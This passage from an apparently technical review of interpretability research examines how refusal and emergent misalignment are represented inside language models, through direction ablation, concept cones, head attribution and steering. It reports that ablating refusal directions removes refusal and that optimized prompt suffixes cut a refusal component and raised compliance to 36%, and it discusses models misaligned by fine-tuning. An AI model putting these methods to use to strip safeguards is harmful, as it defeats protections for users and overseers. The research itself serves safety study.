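and that the researcher has found the four *b* directions but not *t*. Each has a cosine of 0.5 with *t*, so ablating one removes a quarter of the signal. The researcher would need all four to eliminate refusal, yet ablating *t* alone would do the same. A claim that refusal needs four directions should therefore include a search inside their subspace for one direction that works as well.

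The same plot should show the share of coherent answers and, at every step, the result for random subspaces matched on rank and variance. To tell redundant directions from ones whose effects add up, the researcher can use the interaction formula to compare joint ablations with individual ones.

Different extraction methods or sets of prompts should also find similar subspaces. One measure of similarity for two subspaces of rank *k* is

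overlap = (sum of squared cosines between their basis vectors)/*k*

This is 1 if they are identical and about *k*/*d* if they are random subspaces of a *d*-dimensional space. Nadaf computed persona subspaces of rank 4 in four unrelated fields and found an average overlap of 0.513, compared with 4/5,120 = 0.0008 for random ones. But subspaces for writing style overlapped even more across the same fields, at 0.801, so high agreement doesn't establish what a subspace represents. (The shared persona subspace overlapped the shared style subspace by only 0.182, which suggests that it was mostly something else.)

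The random baseline can also be too easy to beat. At the last prompt token in OLMo-3 7B, activations effectively vary in about 15 dimensions, although the space has thousands. Reblitz-Richardson found that random directions matched to this variation had cosines of up to 0.41 at the 95th percentile. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore unremarkable there, even though it would stand out against the usual baseline.

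The same study includes a real curve of this kind, made by swapping instead of ablating. Reblitz-Richardson took closely matched pairs of requests and swapped only the part of the activation that lay in a subspace representing moral content. The outcome was the share of the full swap's effect that this reproduced, measured on the model's internal signals for refusal and for moral judgment:

| Dimensions swapped | Refusal | Moral judgment |
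|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5% |
| 3 | 27% | 46% |
| 8 | 22% | 59% |
| 16 | 24% | 66% |

Random directions transferred almost nothing at any rank. The moral judgment signal seems to draw on many dimensions of this subspace, while dimensions after the third add nothing to the transfer of refusal. Swapping a single harm direction transferred 33% of the refusal effect, more than all 16 moral dimensions did, which again shows that the choice of direction matters. The comparison between the two signals is uncertain because the 95% interval for a closely related difference included zero. The experiment also measured internal coordinates, not the model's answers.

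### Concept cones

Wollschläger and colleagues present the best-known evidence that refusal involves more than one direction. They extended their optimization method to search for *concept cones*, regions in which every direction can control refusal. For basis vectors *b*₁ to *b*ₙ at right angles to one another, the cone contains every combination

λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. In two dimensions this is the quarter of the plane between *b*₁ and *b*₂. Negative values are excluded because they could push against refusal. Every direction in the cone should make refusal more likely when added and remove it when ablated, without changing the answers to harmless prompts.

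Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They judged each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. The weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and did so sooner in smaller models. The researchers suggest that larger models have more room for distinct directions because their residual streams have more entries (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one).

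These results refute the claim that only one direction can switch refusal on and off. They are weaker evidence that the model uses several, because a cone of such directions can exist even when refusal depends on a single coordinate. Suppose a model refuses exactly when its coordinate along *t*, the direction in the earlier example, is at least 8. Harmful prompts produce the activation 10*t* and harmless ones produce zero. Ablating *b*₁ from a harmful prompt lowers the coordinate along *t* from 10 to 7.5, so refusal stops. Adding 20*b*₁ to a harmless prompt raises it from 0 to 10, so refusal starts. Every other direction in the four-dimensional cone has a cosine of at least 0.5 with *t*, so it passes both tests too.

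In a five-dimensional version of this example, ablating one basis vector removes only a fifth of the signal, leaving exactly 8, and the model still refuses. This would explain why cones have a limited number of dimensions and why, as Wollschläger and colleagues observe, the basis vectors at the edges tend to fail first. Other explanations would also fit, but the existence of a cone doesn't settle how many coordinates the model reads.

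Another of their experiments offers some evidence that the directions differ in function. In Gemma 2 2B, they sampled several directions from a cone and kept the most effective one for each prompt. This worked better than generating the same number of answers with one direction and keeping the best, so different directions probably suit different prompts. The advantage disappeared with large numbers of samples.

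### Why orthogonal directions need not be independent

If *r* and *v* are at right angles, ablating *v* from an activation leaves its coordinate along *r* unchanged. But this holds only for the edited activation, because a later layer might read *v* and write along *r*. In that case, ablating *v* before that layer also removes what the layer would have written along *r*.

Wollschläger and colleagues optimized a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-of-means direction. On 128 harmful prompts, ablating either direction changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

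A direction at right angles to the difference of means has the same average coordinate on harmful and harmless prompts at the layer and token that supplied the averages. It therefore can't explain the average difference between the two sets of prompts there. Refusal may still need it, just as a lamp needs electricity even when only the switch determines whether it is on. Setting the coordinate to its harmless average, instead of to zero, would help to distinguish a direction that refusal merely needs from one that explains the difference.

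To rule out influence through later layers, Wollschläger and colleagues define a stricter condition called *representational independence*. Let *h* be the activation at some layer in an ordinary run, *h*₋ᵥ the activation there when *v* has been ablated at every layer so far, and *h*₋ᵣ the same for *r*. The two directions are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

cos(*h*, *r*) = cos(*h*₋ᵥ, *r*)  and  cos(*h*, *v*) = cos(*h*₋ᵣ, *v*)

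In practice, they penalized differences between these cosines at the last token while optimizing a new direction, so the directions they found satisfy the condition only approximately.

Ablating one direction can change an activation's cosine with another direction without changing its coordinate along that direction. For *h* = (3, 4), the cosine with (1, 0) is 0.6. Ablating (0, 1) leaves (3, 0), whose cosine with (1, 0) is 1, although the first coordinate is still 3. The change is small when the removed component is a small part of the activation. For example, if the component makes up 10% of the length, the cosine rises by about 0.5%.

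Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that were approximately independent of the difference-of-means direction and of one another. Each affected refusal clearly more than a random direction did, but those found later had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together removed more refusal, and ablating four or more removed more than ablating the difference-of-means direction did. Ablating several difference-of-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar improvement.

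Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that the directions correspond to distinct mechanisms. The joint ablations are the best evidence for this, but they don't rule out a single mechanism. In the earlier example, ablating one of the four *b* directions leaves the others' coordinates unchanged, and ablating more of them removes more of the signal, yet all four feed one coordinate. Representational independence shows that two directions don't substantially affect each other. To show that they belong to different mechanisms, researchers would also have to show that their effects don't meet in the same later coordinate, or that they control different kinds of refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they optimized every direction toward the same example answers, which may have made it harder to find distinct mechanisms.

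They also tested whether inputs can change the model's activations along these directions. They optimized strings to append to harmful prompts, rewarding both compliance and a smaller component along the first independent direction. The component shrank, and the model complied 36% of the time, about as often as when they ablated the direction. So a prompt can reduce this component, but because they also optimized the strings for compliance, the experiment doesn't show that the reduction caused the model to comply.

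### Two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2

Directions that control different kinds of refusal would be more convincing evidence of separate mechanisms. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) looked for such directions in Gemma-2 9B. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" At layer 20, the direction separating harmful from neutral prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.25 with the direction separating self-reference from neutral prompts.

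They then used a sparse autoencoder to find the 250 features most associated with each kind of prompt, and removed each set:

| Features removed | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of self-reference requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harm features | 55% | 100% |
| Self-reference features | 95% | 35% |

Removing random features had no effect. Half of the apparent double dissociation depends on what counts as refusal. When a judge model scored how far the answers complied, removing the self-reference features raised the score by only 0.20 on a 0-to-5 scale (95% interval −0.15 to 0.55). Most of the change was from formal refusals to polite deflections, and the model still disclosed very little.

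The directions also affect how the model refuses. Khindkar and Povarova added the harm direction while Gemma was refusing self-reference requests. At twice the direction's natural strength, words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.2 for random directions. Gemma still refused more than 80% of the time. Adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests had a much smaller effect on wording. Joad and colleagues had also found that directions for different kinds of refusal produced different styles of refusal.

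Khindkar and Povarova favor two separate circuits over two detectors feeding a shared refusal mechanism, because the effects of the two feature sets differed across layers. But at layer 31, removing the harm features also increased compliance with self-reference requests, which fits a shared late stage at least as well. The directions came from only 10 prompts of each kind, and most ablation tests used 10 to 20 prompts, so the study is best read as good evidence that the two kinds of refusal differ somewhere before the final layers.

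### A direction shared by misaligned models

There is evidence that one direction accounts for most of emergent misalignment, a broad disposition. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) studied models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice, and Nadaf reports their main results. The models' misalignment directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. In one model, ablating its direction at every layer reduced misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, while ablating it at one layer reduced them to 4%. Ablating the same direction in two models trained on other data removed 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

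This makes it unlikely that misalignment in these models depends on many equally important directions. Soligo and colleagues caution that finding one effective direction doesn't rule out a more complex representation. All the models were also fine-tuned from the same starting model, which may explain part of the agreement.

The result also shows why incomplete removal is weak evidence of distribution. Ablating Nadaf's persona subspace, which was found before any misaligned training, removed only 36% of the misalignment in the finished model. In the other study, ablating a single direction computed from a misaligned model removed almost all of it, though the two studies measured misalignment differently. Someone who had seen only the 36% result might have concluded that most of the misalignment was spread over many other directions.

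Nadaf describes another finding from Soligo and colleagues that illustrates the problem with orthogonality. One fine-tuning update wrote along a direction with a cosine of only 0.04 to the misalignment direction, but it still depended on the misalignment direction later in the model to produce misalignment.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether the shared direction extends to other training data. In an OLMo model, the directions from bad medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the medical direction had a cosine similarity of −0.04 with one from insecure code. Format seems to be part of the reason, because when they rewrote the medical data as code for a Qwen model, the new direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the original.

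They also ablated directions in the OLMo model trained on medical advice. Ablating the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but ablating the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.28%. The increase is hard to interpret without knowing what ablating a random direction would do. Still, the result clearly counts against the claim that one direction mediates all emergent misalignment. It doesn't show that misalignment is distributed within either model, since ablating the medical model's own direction removed 71% of its misaligned answers. Each fine-tuned model could depend mainly on one direction, even if that direction differs between models.

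### Many components can write one direction

A behavior can also be distributed over many attention heads even when a single direction carries it, because any number of heads can write along the same direction.

Refusal in OLMo-3 is an example of a distributed disposition. Reblitz-Richardson scored how specifically each head writes to refusal at the end of the prompt. The highest-scoring head accounted for 11.7% of the total, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. One of the top ten wrote against refusal. MLP layers contributed 38% of what the model wrote to the refusal signal.

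These figures depend on handling the model's normalization correctly. In an initial analysis, the contributions added up to about three times the actual signal, and the MLP share appeared to be only 23%. After Reblitz-Richardson corrected for normalization, the contributions added up almost exactly to the signal. Any attribution of a direction to components should include a check that the contributions add up to the signal.

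Removing one direction from the weights was enough to eliminate refusal in OLMo-3, so the head scores don't support Reblitz-Richardson's description of refusal in this model as "a refusal cone rather than a single direction". The behavior has many sources, but their contributions seem to pass through that one direction.

In other cases, a few heads matter a great deal. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. From 368 heads in each model, they chose the five that contributed most to its misalignment direction. Three of the five were the same in all three models. They then replaced the five heads' outputs with those of the original model:

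| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random figures are averages over ten sets of heads from the same layers, and the chosen heads reduced misalignment more than any of those sets did. The share of coherent answers rose slightly in all three models, so damage to the models doesn't explain the drop in misalignment. The test covered only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, and more than half of the medical model's misalignment remained.

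Haseeb and Tahir also copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model into another. On fixed pairs of answers, this restored between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on the model's preference. The heads therefore function similarly in all three models, though these models too share a starting point and have similar training data.

A disposition can be spread over many tokens without being spread over many attention heads. In *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) studied refusal, sycophancy and changes of style, which can show up throughout a long answer. They compared contrasting long answers to identify the heads that mediated each behavior, and could then steer it using a few heads.

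### The limits of nonlinear explanations

If no set of directions accounts for a disposition, a researcher might look for a nonlinear encoding. But a flexible enough nonlinear method can find an encoding of almost anything.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies *causal abstraction*, a way of testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. A researcher fits a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. If the map is right, changing a variable through the network's activations should have the same effect on the output as changing it in the algorithm.

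Researchers usually allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues prove that without this restriction, a map exists between any network and any algorithm under a few fairly weak conditions. The main ones are that the network solves the task, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer can still lead to any output. Such a map can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. It can recover the network's input from the activation, compute the algorithm's answer, and produce an activation that makes the network give that answer.

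They also showed that this can happen in practice. Using language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, they tested a simple algorithm for completing a sentence with the right name. Nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly on held-out examples, even when the networks had random weights and couldn't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a complex nonlinear map fitted almost perfectly throughout training. A linear map came close only once the model was fully trained.

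The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that a researcher could learn one from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Even so, the perfect scores in random networks show that testing a map on held-out examples of the same kind isn't enough to rule out a spurious one.

For a disposition, this means that the claim "some nonlinear function of the activations mediates refusal" is almost impossible to refute. To make it testable, a researcher would fix the form and size of the function in advance, fit the same function to a randomly initialized copy of the model as a control, and test it on kinds of prompt not used for fitting. The complexity of the function should count as part of the result, since simpler functions began to work as the name-completion model trained. Swapping in part of a real activation from a matched prompt avoids the problem because it doesn't require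 fitting a function.
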